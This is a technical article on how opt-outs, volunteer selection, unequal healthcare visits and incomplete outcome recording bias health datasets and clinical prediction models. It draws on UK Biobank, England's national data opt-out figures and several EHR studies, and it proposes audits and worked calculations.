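UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010, and about 503,000 (5.5%) joined. Fry and colleagues (2017) found that volunteers smoked less, were less often obese and reported fewer illnesses than the general population, and lived in less deprived areas than people who did not join. At ages 70 to 74, the volunteers' death rate was lower than the general population's by 46% among men and 56% among women. A model that learned the average risk of death from these volunteers would probably greatly underestimate the risk for most people of the same age, unless its other inputs accounted for the difference.

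All of Us, a US programme that recruits from under-represented groups, has a very different mix of participants. A 2024 paper on its first 245,000 or so genomes reports that 77% of participants came from communities historically under-represented in medical research, and 46% from under-represented racial and ethnic minorities. Such recruitment can correct a group's share of the dataset, but the members who join may still differ from those who don't, because they had to hear about the programme, trust it and find the time. Weighting can reduce these differences only to the extent that the dataset includes the traits that led people to volunteer.

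### The national opt-out in England

England offers the best view of a national opt-out system because the National Health Service (NHS) publishes opt-out counts for the whole country. Since May 2018, patients have been able to register a national data opt-out, which stops the use of their confidential data for research and planning, with exemptions such as legal requirements and court orders. A separate "type 1" opt-out, which patients register with their general practitioner (GP), applies to data held by the GP practice.

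In May 2021 the government announced a central database of GP records, and campaigners urged people to opt out before a deadline in June. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) found in *NHS national data opt-outs* that the total number of opt-outs rose by 1.34 million in a month. The opt-out rate then stayed almost level for years, according to their figures, NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* and the *UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, a survey of public attitudes by Understanding Patient Data.

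| Date | Share of patients registered with a GP who had opted out |
|---|---|
| 31 May 2021 | 2.77% |
| 30 June 2021 | 4.97% |
| 1 November 2021 | 5.39% |
| November 2024 | 5.40% |
| 31 May 2026 | 5.62% |

The national rate conceals a good deal of variation. These are Tazare and colleagues' figures for some of the groups they compared:

| Group | End of May 2021 | End of June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
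| Women and girls | 3.02% | 5.53% |
| Men and boys | 2.51% | 4.41% |
| Ages 0–9 | 1.25% | 1.38% |
| Ages 30–39 | 3.15% | 6.37% |
| Ages 40–49 | 2.89% | 6.04% |
| Ages 90 and over | 2.53% | 2.77% |

Opt-out rates varied even more by place. By the end of June the rate was 2.31% in Doncaster and 11.35% in Oldham, and during that month it more than tripled in Leicester. Tazare and colleagues found no clear relationship between a practice's opt-out rate and the deprivation of its area. That is reassuring, but they compared areas, and poorer patients within an area could still opt out more or less often than their neighbours.

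Opt-outs rose again in 2026, during a campaign against the NHS Federated Data Platform. The US company Palantir supplies this software, which combines information from different parts of the health service. James Frith, the health innovation minister, told MPs in August that there had been about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*). That is about 0.1% of the population. Part of the rise came before 31 May, so the August rate was probably no higher than about 5.7%. In his letter, Frith also put the rate before the 2021 surge at below 1%, which conflicts with the official counts that Tazare and colleagues used.

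The campaign has continued, and by late September 44,000 people had filed legal objections to the platform, according to *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later, the doctors' campaign group DAUK counted 112 MPs who wanted the government to use a break clause in February 2027 (*Public and politicians urged to back NHS Palantir campaign*, 2026). The government reportedly still planned to extend the contract in November, according to *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir* (Colbert and Chowdhury, 2026). Another surge in opt-outs is therefore quite possible.

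The national opt-out doesn't currently apply to the platform, according to a ministerial answer that UK Parliament published in June 2026. If someone opts out because of Palantir, their data therefore stays in the platform but is left out of many research datasets.

Opting out can also leave a partial record. Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records* reproduces an answer in which the government says that CPRD, a research database of GP records, receives no new data about a patient after either type of opt-out. If older entries remain, the patient's record stops at the opt-out. An analyst who doesn't know why could mistake the missing entries for good health, so it's worth asking a data supplier how it marks the date of an opt-out.

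### Why people refuse

*Cohort 3*, NHS England's 2025 report on public discussions, covers 18 hours of workshops with just over 100 members of the public, interviews and small-group discussions with 72 people from seldom-heard groups, and a survey of 2,006 people. Many participants regarded the choice to opt out as a fundamental right, whether or not they would use it themselves. But by the end of the workshops, around a quarter of the people in them saw a strong argument for allowing no opt-out, on the grounds that patients receive free care and owe something in return.

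Many participants worried that companies would misuse or sell data. Transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse particularly feared that someone could use even de-identified data against them. If such fears lead people to refuse to share their data, a dataset will lack some of those whose care most needs study, and better security may not persuade them to share it. The workshops recommended keeping the opt-out for research and removing it for NHS planning.

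Surveys are an unreliable way to find out who has opted out, because many people don't know their own status. In Understanding Patient Data's survey of 1,279 UK adults in May 2026, 27% thought they had opted out. That is about five times the official English rate, so most of them probably haven't. They were more confident than average that the NHS protects data (64% against 52%). Women reported opting out less often than men, although the official counts show the opposite. The survey also suggests that the true rate could rise a lot if the NHS made the choice clearer.

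Patients across the European Union will soon have a similar right to opt out. The European Health Data Space, a regulation that entered into force in March 2025, creates a common system for researchers and others to apply to use health data. Its rules on this use apply to most kinds of data from 26 March 2029, and to some others, including genomic data, from March 2031. People may opt out at any time without giving a reason, and may change their minds later. Member states may still allow some uses of opted-out data for important public purposes, so the same refusal could have different effects in different countries. Developers who plan to train models on this data can also expect refusal rates to differ between countries and to change quickly, as England's did in 2021.

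### How large the bias can be

Tazare and colleagues warn that opt-outs can distort research in unpredictable ways. medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time*, by a British privacy campaign group, takes the opposite position, that opt-outs have had no material effect. A simple identity helps to test both claims. If r is the share of people who opted out, then

true prevalence = (1 − r) × prevalence among those in + r × prevalence among those out.

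Subtracting the true prevalence from the prevalence among those in gives

bias = r × (prevalence among those in − prevalence among those out).

Opt-outs cause a large bias only when many people opt out and they differ greatly from those who stay in the dataset. Suppose 10% of the people in a dataset have a disease, compared with 20% of those who opted out. If 5% of people opted out, the true rate is 10.5%, so the dataset is off by half a percentage point. If 20% of a subgroup opted out and the disease rates are the same, the true rate for that subgroup is 12%.

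The same calculation works for opt-in and volunteer data, with r as the share who did not join. The last column of the table gives the ratio between prevalence in people missing from the data and in people included that would make the true prevalence a tenth higher than the recorded one, for example 11% instead of 10%.

| People missing | Share missing | True prevalence, if 10% of those in and 20% of those out have the disease | Ratio that makes the true figure a tenth higher |
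|---|---|---|---|
| England, May 2026 | 5.62% | 10.6% | 2.8 |
| Oldham, June 2021 | 11.35% | 11.1% | 1.9 |
| If everyone who believes they have opted out did so | 27% | 12.7% | 1.4 |
| Opt-in group in South Australia | 78.7% | 17.9% | 1.1 |
| UK Biobank | 94.5% | 19.5% | 1.1 |

At England's current opt-out rate, a condition would have to be nearly three times as common among people who opted out as among everyone else to cause a 10% relative error in its national prevalence figure. That's possible for some conditions, perhaps ones that carry stigma, but it seems unlikely for most. For UK Biobank, a difference of about 10% between volunteers and everyone else would cause the same error.

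Elwood's cancer registry lacked consent from 10.4% of patients with invasive cancer. The cancer had spread in 3% of the patients who consented and 13% of the others, or about 4% overall. A registry limited to patients who consented would therefore have underestimated the rate of spread by about one percentage point, or a quarter of the true rate.

medConfidential is therefore probably right about most national averages. Some of its evidence is weaker than its conclusion, though. It argues that if opt-outs had affected patients, researchers would have noticed when they used the national pandemic dataset, which respected the type 1 opt-out. But researchers can't easily notice a difference between the people in a dataset and people who aren't there. It also points out that opt-out rates are broadly flat across levels of deprivation, which leaves out differences in health.

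medConfidential is right to complain that the case for harm from opt-outs is hypothetical. Tazare and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure the effect on any particular study, and they rely on invented examples. In one, researchers use the records of 10 million adults to detect a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. They have an 80% chance of detecting it with everyone included, 78% if 5% of people opt out at random, and 71% if 20% do. At current opt-out rates, the smaller sample therefore makes little difference, although it could matter more in a study of a small group.

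Their other example concerns associations. They simulated a population in which anxiety and a rare cancer were unrelated. When only one of the two conditions affected opting out, the estimated association stayed correct, but when both did, a false one could appear. The size of the error depends on how the two conditions combine. The odds ratio, a measure of association that equals 1 when two conditions are unrelated, gets multiplied by

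(stay rate with both × stay rate with neither) / (stay rate with anxiety only × stay rate with cancer only).

Suppose 5% of people with neither condition opt out, 10% of those with only one, and 20% of those with both. If anxiety has no effect on the other condition, the odds ratio among the people who remain would be (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.90), or about 0.94, instead of 1. This small error would make anxiety look slightly protective, and a larger sample would not remove it.

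For a prediction model, the identity applies separately to each set of covariate values X. Among patients with the same X, the error in P(Y | X) is the share who opted out times the difference in outcome rates between those who stayed in and those who opted out. If that difference is zero, opt-outs cause only covariate shift, as with other kinds of selection. Opting out doesn't affect a person's care, so clinicians may well use the model on people who opted out.

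### What an analyst can learn from aggregate counts

Analysts can study refusal without using the records of anyone who refused. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* gives weekly opt-out counts from May 2021 by age band, gender and area, with a measure of local deprivation. Separate files give counts for each GP practice and for each combination of age and gender. Analysts can use these files to find r for the practices that supply a dataset, and to check whether it rose sharply during the years the data cover.

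The counts also show how much opt-outs have changed the age mix. In June 2021, children under 10 made up 10.9% of registered patients in England and 11.3% of those who had not opted out. For people aged 30 to 39, the shares were 14.8% and 14.6%. These shifts are small, and an analyst can correct for them because the counts include age.

The dashboard has no counts by ethnicity, diagnosis or use of care, which would be more useful. Its deprivation measure describes places, so analysts can't use it to find out whether the poorer patients at a practice opted out more often. A high rate at one practice may not reflect its patients' views. medConfidential reports that fewer than ten practices account for 10% of all type 1 opt-outs in England, and suspects that the way they register new patients is partly responsible. A dataset that includes one of those practices could lose many patients for an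 administrative reason.

The counts give r but not the health of those who opted out, so the analyst has to make assumptions about it. A sensible approach is to recalculate the main results assuming the outcome is half as common, equally common and twice as common among those who opted out as among those who stayed in. Each calculation should use both the average r and the highest r of any subgroup that matters for the model. If a subgroup's predicted risk would change enough to alter its care, the developers should report the range rather than a single figure.

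## Comparing how fully each group's covariates are recorded

Patients in the same dataset can differ a lot in how much it contains about them. People don't visit doctors at random, so whether someone has a health record, and how long it is, carries information about their health and access to care. Researchers call this informed presence. *Illustrating Informed Presence Bias in Electronic Health Records Data* (Phelan, Bhavsar and Goldstein, 2017) shows that how patients interact with a health system affects which data the system records.

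### More visits lead to more diagnoses

McGee, Haneuse and colleagues (2022) note in *On the Nature of Informative Presence Bias* that more contact with the health system gives more opportunities for diagnosis. Suppose that doctors have a 30% chance of finding and coding a condition at each visit by someone who has it. They miss it at all n visits with probability 0.7ⁿ, so the chance that it gets recorded is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 51% after two visits and 94% after eight. If 10% of people in each of two groups have the condition, but one group averages two visits and the other eight, the dataset will show rates of roughly 5.1% and 9.4%. An analyst who ignored the number of visits might conclude that the condition is nearly twice as common in the second group.

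The formula treats every visit as an independent chance of detection, which is too optimistic because a doctor who dismissed a symptom once may well dismiss it again. The chance of detection also varies between conditions. Goldstein and colleagues (2016), whose paper the blog Healthcare Economist summarises, cite a study of diagnosis codes for 32 conditions. The codes identified 83.1% of patients with metastatic cancer and 63.6% of those with complicated diabetes, but only 9.3% of those with weight loss.

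Extra visits can also add false diagnoses, because doctors sometimes enter a code for a disease they are only trying to rule out. Suppose that in the example this happens at 1% of visits by people without the condition.

| | Two visits | Eight visits |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of the condition | 10% | 10% |
| Rate in the dataset | 6.9% | 16.4% |
| Patients with the code who have the condition | 74% | 58% |
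| Patients without the code who have the condition | 5.3% | 0.7% |

A 0 is therefore more trustworthy, and a 1 less trustworthy, for patients with many visits. Disadvantaged groups don't always have too few diagnoses on file. *Unveiling health disparities* (2025), which compares transgender patients with matched controls, suggests that some transgender patients may be overdiagnosed because they have more contact with doctors, for example while seeking gender-affirming care.

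### Poor health and good access both produce full records

Someone with 20 visits in a year may be very ill, or may have a minor complaint, generous insurance and a clinic nearby. To measure how much of the difference in records comes from illness, researchers need an indicator of health that doesn't depend on how much is in the record. Most illness scores do depend on it, because analysts calculate them from diagnosis codes.

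Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured patients' health by the class that anaesthetists assign before a procedure. The anaesthetist examines the patient, can talk to relatives and other doctors, and can order more tests if something is unclear. For 10,000 patients at three New York hospitals, the researchers counted the days in the previous year on which each had a laboratory result or a medication order. The ratios below compare each class with the healthiest, adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, procedure, type of admission and whether the case was an emergency.

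| Class | Patient's health | Days with laboratory results | Days with medication orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Mild disease | 1.47 | 1.74 |
| 3 | Severe disease | 3.38 | 4.78 |
| 4 | Severe disease that constantly threatens life | 5.05 | 6.85 |

Illness therefore has a large effect on the amount of data, but the same study also includes a group of mostly young patients with full records. Patients whose main diagnosis concerned pregnancy or childbirth averaged 6.3 days with laboratory results, compared with 5.2 for patients with circulatory disease, probably because pregnant women have routine tests scheduled. All 10,000 patients had reached a hospital for a procedure, so the study can't show how much poor access shortens the records of people who are just as ill.

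Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year to study how well doctors' decisions to order tests predict three-year survival. For 233 of 272 types of laboratory test (86%), simply having the test on file predicted survival, even after adjustment for age, sex and race.

They then compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of that type. For 174 types of test, timing or the result improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). Doctors rarely test patients at 4 am unless they are worried about them, and 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at that hour survived, compared with 93.0%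 of patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm.

Having a test on file usually predicted worse survival, but for 22 types of test it predicted better survival. These included cholesterol and prostate tests, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. They probably predicted better survival because people who attend check-ups are healthier to begin with, have better access to care, or both. A cholesterol test can't do much by itself to keep someone alive for three years. It therefore makes sense for an auditor to count check-up tests separately from tests that doctors order when they suspect serious illness.

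Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative Presence and Observation*, point out that using the type, timing and frequency of measurements could make prediction models more accurate. This is plausible given the Boston results, but a model could also predict lower risk for someone who wasn't tested because they couldn't afford the appointment. Deciding whether to give a model indicators of missing values is part of choosing its inputs.

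### Differences in testing between comparable patients

Groups can also differ in the tests that they get once they have reached a doctor. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, studied emergency visits by Black and White adults at one hospital in Boston and one in Michigan. They matched each Black patient's visit, where possible, to a White patient's visit with the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency). These are the shares of matched visits in Boston at which patients had each test:

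| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin, a sign of heart damage | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The differences in Michigan were similar. Nurses may rate Black patients as less urgent than White patients with the same problem, in which case matching on triage score would hide part of the gap. But when Chang and colleagues left the score out, the results barely changed.

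The gap in blood count testing in Boston was 9.1 percentage points before matching and 1.7 after. The matched gap is better evidence on whether doctors treat similar patients differently, but developers train models on unmatched data, where blood counts would be missing noticeably more often for Black patients. Chang and colleagues are more concerned about outcomes that depend on a test, since developers often count untested patients as not having the disease.

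Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024), in *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, found a bigger difference in scans, endoscopies and stress tests. They used 3.68 million hospital encounters in four US states where the final diagnosis was only a symptom, such as chest pain or fainting. Among patients sent home from the emergency department, Black patients had 0.74 times the odds of White patients of having a relevant test, after adjustment for hospital, insurance and local income. If 34% of White patients had a test, about 28% of Black patients would have had one. The odds ratio was 0.72 among patients with Medicaid, so the type of insurance doesn't seem to explain the gap. There was no gap among patients admitted to hospital.

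The group with more tests didn't necessarily get better care. Since these encounters ended without a specific diagnosis, most of the tests presumably found nothing. Ellenbogen and colleagues suggest that White patients may get too many tests, and that Black patients may be at greater risk of a missed diagnosis.

In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) found one difference reversed in intensive care. They studied lactate tests, which help doctors judge how severe sepsis is, in 15,601 patients at the same Boston hospital that Chang and colleagues used. Black patients had 1.19 times the odds of White patients of being tested on the first day. Over the whole stay, staff tested women 6% less often than men, and patients with private insurance 7% more often than other patients. An auditor should therefore check each important test in each setting, because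 a gap in one does not reliably predict gaps in the others.

### Adjusting for the number of visits

If more visits lead to more recorded diagnoses, one remedy is to compare patients who have had the same number of visits. Suppose two unrelated conditions each affect 10% of people, and each visit has a 30% chance of detecting each condition a patient has. Half of the patients have two visits and half have eight. In the combined data, the conditions appear related, with an odds ratio of about 1.10, because patients with eight visits are more likely to have both recorded. Among patients with the same number of visits, the odds ratio is 1.

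Goldstein and colleagues tested this adjustment in simulations based on EHRs from Duke University's health system. According to Healthcare Economist, it could remove the bias and made the most difference for poorly recorded diagnoses. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* used real records of young adults in New York, in which the association between asthma and diabetes was significantly stronger than in health surveys. Methods that accounted for missing data or differences in healthcare use weakened the association, and a method based on causal inference brought it closest to the survey results.

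But adjustment can also create a bias. Weiskopf and colleagues describe healthcare utilisation as a collider, a shared effect of two other variables. Comparing only people with similar numbers of visits can therefore create a false association, just as opt-outs can when two conditions affect opting out. Suppose diabetes and depression are unrelated, and frequent visitors make up 20% of people with neither condition, 40% of those with one and 60% of those with both. The formula used for opt-outs then gives an odds ratio of 0.75 among frequent visitors. Diabetes would appear to protect against depression, because a frequent visitor without diabetes is more likely to have another reason for visiting, such as depression. Goldstein and colleagues argue that this bias is usually smaller than the bias that adjustment removes. That may be true for most pairs of diseases, but it's worth running an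 analysis both with and without the adjustment.

The adjustment can also be too weak. *Unveiling health disparities* notes that controlling for visits is often insufficient, because doctors record some diagnoses more reliably than others. The type of visit also matters, since eight physiotherapy appointments probably offer fewer chances to find kidney disease than two appointments with a family doctor.

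If uninsured patients have shorter records because they make fewer visits, comparing them with insured patients who make equally few visits removes the difference that an audit of access is meant to find. Such an audit should therefore start by comparing how often each group makes visits.

### The recording audit

The auditor picks a fixed period before the date of prediction, such as two years, and calculates five things for each group:

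1. **Visits per patient.** The share of patients with no visits or only one is more informative than the average, which a few very ill people can raise. Emergency, specialist and check-up visits need separate counts.
2. **Gaps between visits.** Gianfrancesco and Goldstein warn that a patient who disappears for a long time and then returns can look like someone who simply needed few visits. The longest gap helps to identify these patients.
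3. **Tests per visit.** This shows whether a group gets fewer tests once its members are in front of a doctor.
4. **Share of patients with each covariate on file.** For diagnoses, which are rarely blank, the auditor can instead count how many patients have had a test that could have found the disease.
5. **Days since the last measurement.** A three-year-old blood pressure reading fills the column but may be a poor guide to the patient's blood pressure today.

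The auditor then repeats the comparison among patients who are about equally ill. Matching on diagnosis codes would tend to pair patients who have poor access with patients who are healthier than they are, because codes miss more illness in people who make fewer visits. In the earlier example with false diagnoses, 5.3% of patients without the code had the condition if they had made two visits, compared with 0.7% if they had made eight. Triage scores and anaesthetists' classes are better, though they exist only for people who reached a hospital and may reflect staff bias. Another option is a measured severity, such as how well the heart pumps at the first ultrasound.

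Here is a made-up audit of cholesterol testing in patients who are equally ill:

| Measure, over two years | Private insurance | Public insurance | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per patient | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Typical gap between visits, days | 120 | 120 | 300 |
| Chance of a cholesterol test at each visit | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Patients with a cholesterol result on file | 88% | 62% | 51% |
| Average days since the last result, if there is one | 240 | 300 | 320 |

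Publicly insured and uninsured patients both have fewer test results than privately insured patients, but the rows above show that the causes differ. Counting missing results alone would not reveal this. Uninsured patients are as likely as privately insured patients to get the test at a visit, but they make a third as many visits. Publicly insured patients make as many visits as privately insured patients but get half as many tests at each. The hospital could reduce the gap for publicly insured patients by changing how its doctors order tests, but that would do little for uninsured patients, because they visit less often.

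*Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* (Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues, 2025) describes a Record Strength Score, which measures completeness as the share of required items that a patient's record contains. The score is convenient for comparing groups of patients with the same known disease. However, what a record ought to contain depends on what doctors already know about the patient. Dana's heart failure hasn't been diagnosed, so nobody expects her record to include a heart ultrasound, and she could get a high score without one.

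### Modelling how often patients visit

With several measures of illness, a table of groups and illness levels soon has too few patients in each cell. A visit-intensity model can use all the patients at once. The intensity, λ, is a person's visit rate at a given moment, which can change as their health does. Cook and Lawless (2024), in *Methodological challenges in studying disease processes using observational cohort data*, explain that the times at which doctors observe patients may depend on both disease history and personal characteristics. The model includes a term for each.

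Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities*, used the form

log λ = β₀ + β₁ × severity + β₂ (group).

β₁ describes how much more often people visit as they get sicker. β₂ is the difference between a group and a reference group at the same severity, so it is the coefficient that could reflect access. If β₂ is −0.105, members of the group make about 0.90 times as many visits (exp(−0.105)) as equally ill people in the reference group.

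Nobody observes severity directly, so Chiang and colleagues estimated it from four measurements: how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat, a hormone that rises in heart failure, blood pressure and heart rate. They fitted the model to 2,942 heart failure patients in a New York hospital system who probably got most of their heart care there. Black patients visited 10% less often than White patients with the same severity. They also tended to be sicker at their first visit, by the equivalent of about three more years of disease.

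These two differences can easily cancel out in a simple count of visits. On the model's severity scale, Black patients started 0.22 units higher. If each unit of severity raised the visit rate by 62%, the higher severity would add about 11% to Black patients' visits and almost exactly cancel the 10% reduction. The two groups would then have nearly the same average number of visits, and an auditor who compared only those averages would miss the reduction.

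Ignoring the difference in visits also distorts estimates of how ill people are. In simulated data, a version of the model without the group term for visits underestimated severity in the underserved group by an average of 0.37 units and overestimated it in the other group by 0.33. The full model's average errors were 0.02 or less, but this was an easy test for it because Chiang and colleagues generated the data from the model's assumptions.

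Few researchers have examined visit timing. *Longitudinal studies that use data collected as part of usual care* (Farzanfar, Abumuamar and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 44 studies, published between 2005 and 2015, that followed patients through ordinary care. Twenty-five reported the number of visits per patient, three reported the gaps between visits, and two examined what predicted when patients came. Thirty-eight gave too little information to judge whether visit times were related to the outcome. In the other six they were related, and only one of those studies used a method designed to handle this. Practice may have improved since 2015, but a developer who reuses an older cohort will probably have to examine its visit timing themselves.

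### Patients whom the audit cannot tell apart

All of these checks use only data from people's visits, so a healthy person who rarely needs care can look the same as Dana. A longer gap or a lower visit rate in Dana's group would be concerning, but it wouldn't show which members are ill.

A more elaborate model doesn't solve this. Chiang and colleagues can separate severity from access only by assuming that a given severity produces the same typical measurements in every group. If they let that relationship differ between groups as well, several quite different explanations would fit the data equally well, even with unlimited patients. Their model also depends on measurements from people who came in for care, so it can't estimate how many people with heart failure never did.

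The missing information has to come from outside the record. Linked claims can show care given elsewhere, but not an illness that nobody has diagnosed. Researchers can also survey people about skipped care and conditions they know they have. In All of Us, researchers did this and found more diagnoses missing from the EHRs of people with poor access. To find undiagnosed disease, a hospital would have to examine people who rarely visit. It could invite a random sample of them for a free ultrasound and blood test outside working hours. Even then, those who came would probably have better access than those who didn't, so the hospital should report the attendance rate with the results.

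## Checking whether outcomes are recorded equally

The outcomes in a medical dataset come from the same visits, tests and bills as the covariates, so unequal use of care can distort both. Suppose Dana goes home from hospital, gets worse, and is admitted to a different hospital two weeks later. The first hospital's EHR will show a patient who went home and didn't come back. Developers would train a model on that entry and judge its accuracy against similar ones. Methods that correct the sample or the covariates usually treat the recorded outcomes as true, so they can't repair this error. An auditor should check the outcomes before drawing any conclusion from a model's performance.

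Outcome observability is the probability that an outcome which truly happened appears in the dataset. If Y = 1 for a true outcome and R = 1 for a recorded one, it is P(R = 1 | Y = 1). Provided that the dataset contains no false outcomes,

recorded rate = true rate × observability.

Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The dataset includes 90% of these readmissions in group A and 60% in group B, so the recorded rates are 18% and 12%. A model trained on this dataset will predict risks of 18% and 12%. If the developers test the model on more records from the same hospital, its calibration (the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur) will look perfect in both groups, even though it underestimates group B's risk by 8 percentage points. If nurses phone every patient with a predicted risk above 15%, they will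 phone everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

Developers still use such outcomes. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* uses 40,971 discharges from a hospital in Taiwan to predict readmission to that hospital only. This target is reasonable for planning beds but poor for deciding who needs help after discharge. *Development and external validation of a prediction model for 90-day readmission* covers older patients with lung and heart disease and relies mainly on each hospital's own records. It acknowledges that the readmission rates may be too low and that some hospitals may have captured more readmissions than others.

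### When a group variable makes predictions less fair

Yan's 2025 Duke University dissertation, *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, describes several reasons why observability can differ between groups. Patients who live far from a hospital are less likely to return to it, doctors underdiagnose heart attacks in women, and devices that measure blood oxygen perform differently in Black and White patients.

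The dissertation includes a 2022 study in which Yan, Pencina, Boulware and Goldstein simulated outcomes in two stages. An outcome first happens or doesn't, and the dataset then captures it or doesn't:

log odds of a true outcome = β₀ + β₁ × risk factor + βₛ × group

log odds that the dataset captures a true outcome = γ₀ + γₛ × group

Here βₛ is the effect of group membership on true risk, and γₛ is its effect on recording. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 patients, about half in each group. The researchers trained two models on the recorded outcomes, one with the group variable as an input and one without. They then compared the predictions with the true risks, which are known in a simulation, and repeated the process 1,000 times for each setting.

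Including the group variable in the model made errors more similar between the groups when group membership affected only the true risk, but less similar when it affected only recording. In the recording-only simulation, the dataset captured nearly all outcomes in one group and about 27% in the other. The model without the group variable underestimated risk by about the same amount in both groups. Adding the variable made the model almost perfectly calibrated for the well-recorded group, but its predictions for the other group were much too low.

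A simpler, made-up example with two groups of equal size and no other inputs gives the same pattern. Each error is the predicted rate minus the true rate, in percentage points.

| How group B differs from group A | True rates, A and B | Captured, A and B | Errors without the group variable, A and B | Errors with it, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse recording | 20%, 20% | 90%, 60% | −5, −5 | −2, −8 |
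| Higher risk | 10%, 20% | 90%, 90% | +3.5, −6.5 | −1, −2 |
| Higher risk, better recording | 10%, 20% | 60%, 90% | +2, −8 | −4, −2 |
| Higher risk, worse recording | 20%, 24% | 90%, 60% | −3.8, −7.8 | −2, −9.6 |

The last row is probably the most relevant to unequal access, since people with poor access are often sicker and less well recorded. Yan found that leaving the variable out is generally better in this situation, but this depends on which effect is stronger. If group B's true rate were 40% instead of 24%, including the variable would make the errors more similar.

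Leaving the variable out doesn't fix the missing outcomes, though. In the first row, a model without it gives both groups a risk that is 5 points too low. The errors may not stay equal either, because a model can often infer the group from other inputs, such as a patient's postcode. Chang and colleagues give this as a reason that removing race from a model's inputs may not be enough.

### Why recorded outcomes cannot settle the question

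The simulations suggest that testing models with and without the group variable doesn't show whether to include it. When group membership affected only true risk, adding the variable reduced the difference in calibration between the groups from 0.130 to almost zero. When it affected only how outcomes were recorded, adding the variable reduced the difference from 0.366 to 0.002. The model with the variable did better on the test both times, but in the second case its predictions for the badly recorded group were further from the truth than those of the model without it.

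The AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. It was no more helpful, because the difference in AUC between the groups was the same with and without the variable.

Yan and colleagues then built a simple model of 30-day readmission from one hospital's discharges in 2018 and 2019. Its inputs were age, length of stay, source of admission and five diseases. They compared patients who lived in the hospital's county with patients who lived further away, who might be more likely to go elsewhere if they got worse. Adding a variable for living locally reduced the difference in calibration between the two groups from 1.8 to 1.0 percentage points and barely changed the AUCs. If distance affects only where patients are readmitted, including the variable makes the model underestimate risk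 more for distant patients than for local ones, even though it looks like a small improvement by the usual standards.

This conclusion depends on the researchers' assumption that distance has no effect on true readmission. Patients who travel to a large hospital may well be sicker than local ones, and the hospital's records alone can't show whether they are. Testing the assumption requires data on outcomes from outside the hospital.

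### Estimating observability from claims

The 2025 study in Yan's dissertation, by Yan, Hong, Wilson and Goldstein, estimates observability by comparing an EHR with external data in which the outcome is fully recorded. Measuring data continuity requires linking each patient's EHR to their claims, but this method doesn't require the two datasets to have any patients in common. It has four steps:

1. **Model which dataset each patient comes from.** The researchers pool the two datasets and estimate e, the probability that a patient with given covariates is in the external data.
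2. **Reweight the external data.** Each external patient gets a weight of (1 − e) / e, so patients who resemble the EHR population count for more.
3. **Estimate the true rate and divide.** The weighted outcome rate in the external data is an estimate of the EHR population's true rate. Observability is the recorded rate in the EHR divided by this estimate.
4. **Repeat for each group.** The researchers resample the EHR data many times to get a confidence interval for each group's observability and for the differences between groups.

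Suppose the claims data contain 800 short hospital stays, 20% of which led to readmission, and 200 long stays, 40% of which did. The EHR contains 500 of each, with a recorded readmission rate of 27%. Dividing this by the raw claims rate of 24% would give an observability of 113%, which is impossible. Weighting each short stay in the claims by 0.625 and each long stay by 2.5 makes each type count as 500 stays. The estimated true rate is then 30%, and observability is 27 / 30, or 90%.

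The method relies on several assumptions:

- **Correct outcomes:** every readmission in the EHR really happened, and the external data contain all of them.
- **Overlap:** each kind of patient has some chance of being in either dataset.
- **Equal risk:** patients with the same covariates have the same true risk in both datasets. A hospital that was unusually good at preventing readmissions would break this assumption, and the method would wrongly count the readmissions it prevented as ones it failed to record.
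- **Comparable covariates:** both datasets record the covariates in the same way.

In simulations with 5,000 patients in each dataset, the estimates were close to the true values when the weights accounted for every variable that both predicted the outcome and differed between the datasets. When the weights omitted such a variable, the errors grew as the two populations became less alike. An analyst with real data can't check whether an important variable is missing.

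### Results for patients with kidney failure

The researchers applied the method to patients with kidney failure in Duke's health system. All US patients with this disease are eligible for Medicare, a public insurance programme, whatever their age, so Medicare claims should include nearly all their hospital admissions. The researchers compared 5,564 hospital stays from Duke with 53,009 from claims across North Carolina, using 270 covariates. All the patients had Medicare and went home after their stay.

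| Group | Recorded readmission rate at Duke | Estimated true rate | Observability (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 25.1% | 27.4% | 0.92 (0.87–0.98) |
| Men | 24.8% | 25.3% | 0.98 (0.91–1.08) |
| Women | 25.6% | 30.5% | 0.84 (0.77–0.91) |
| White, not Hispanic | 23.6% | 29.5% | 0.80 (0.69–0.92) |
| Black, not Hispanic | 25.8% | 26.8% | 0.93 (0.90–1.04) |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 26.3% | 0.57 (0.31–0.84) |

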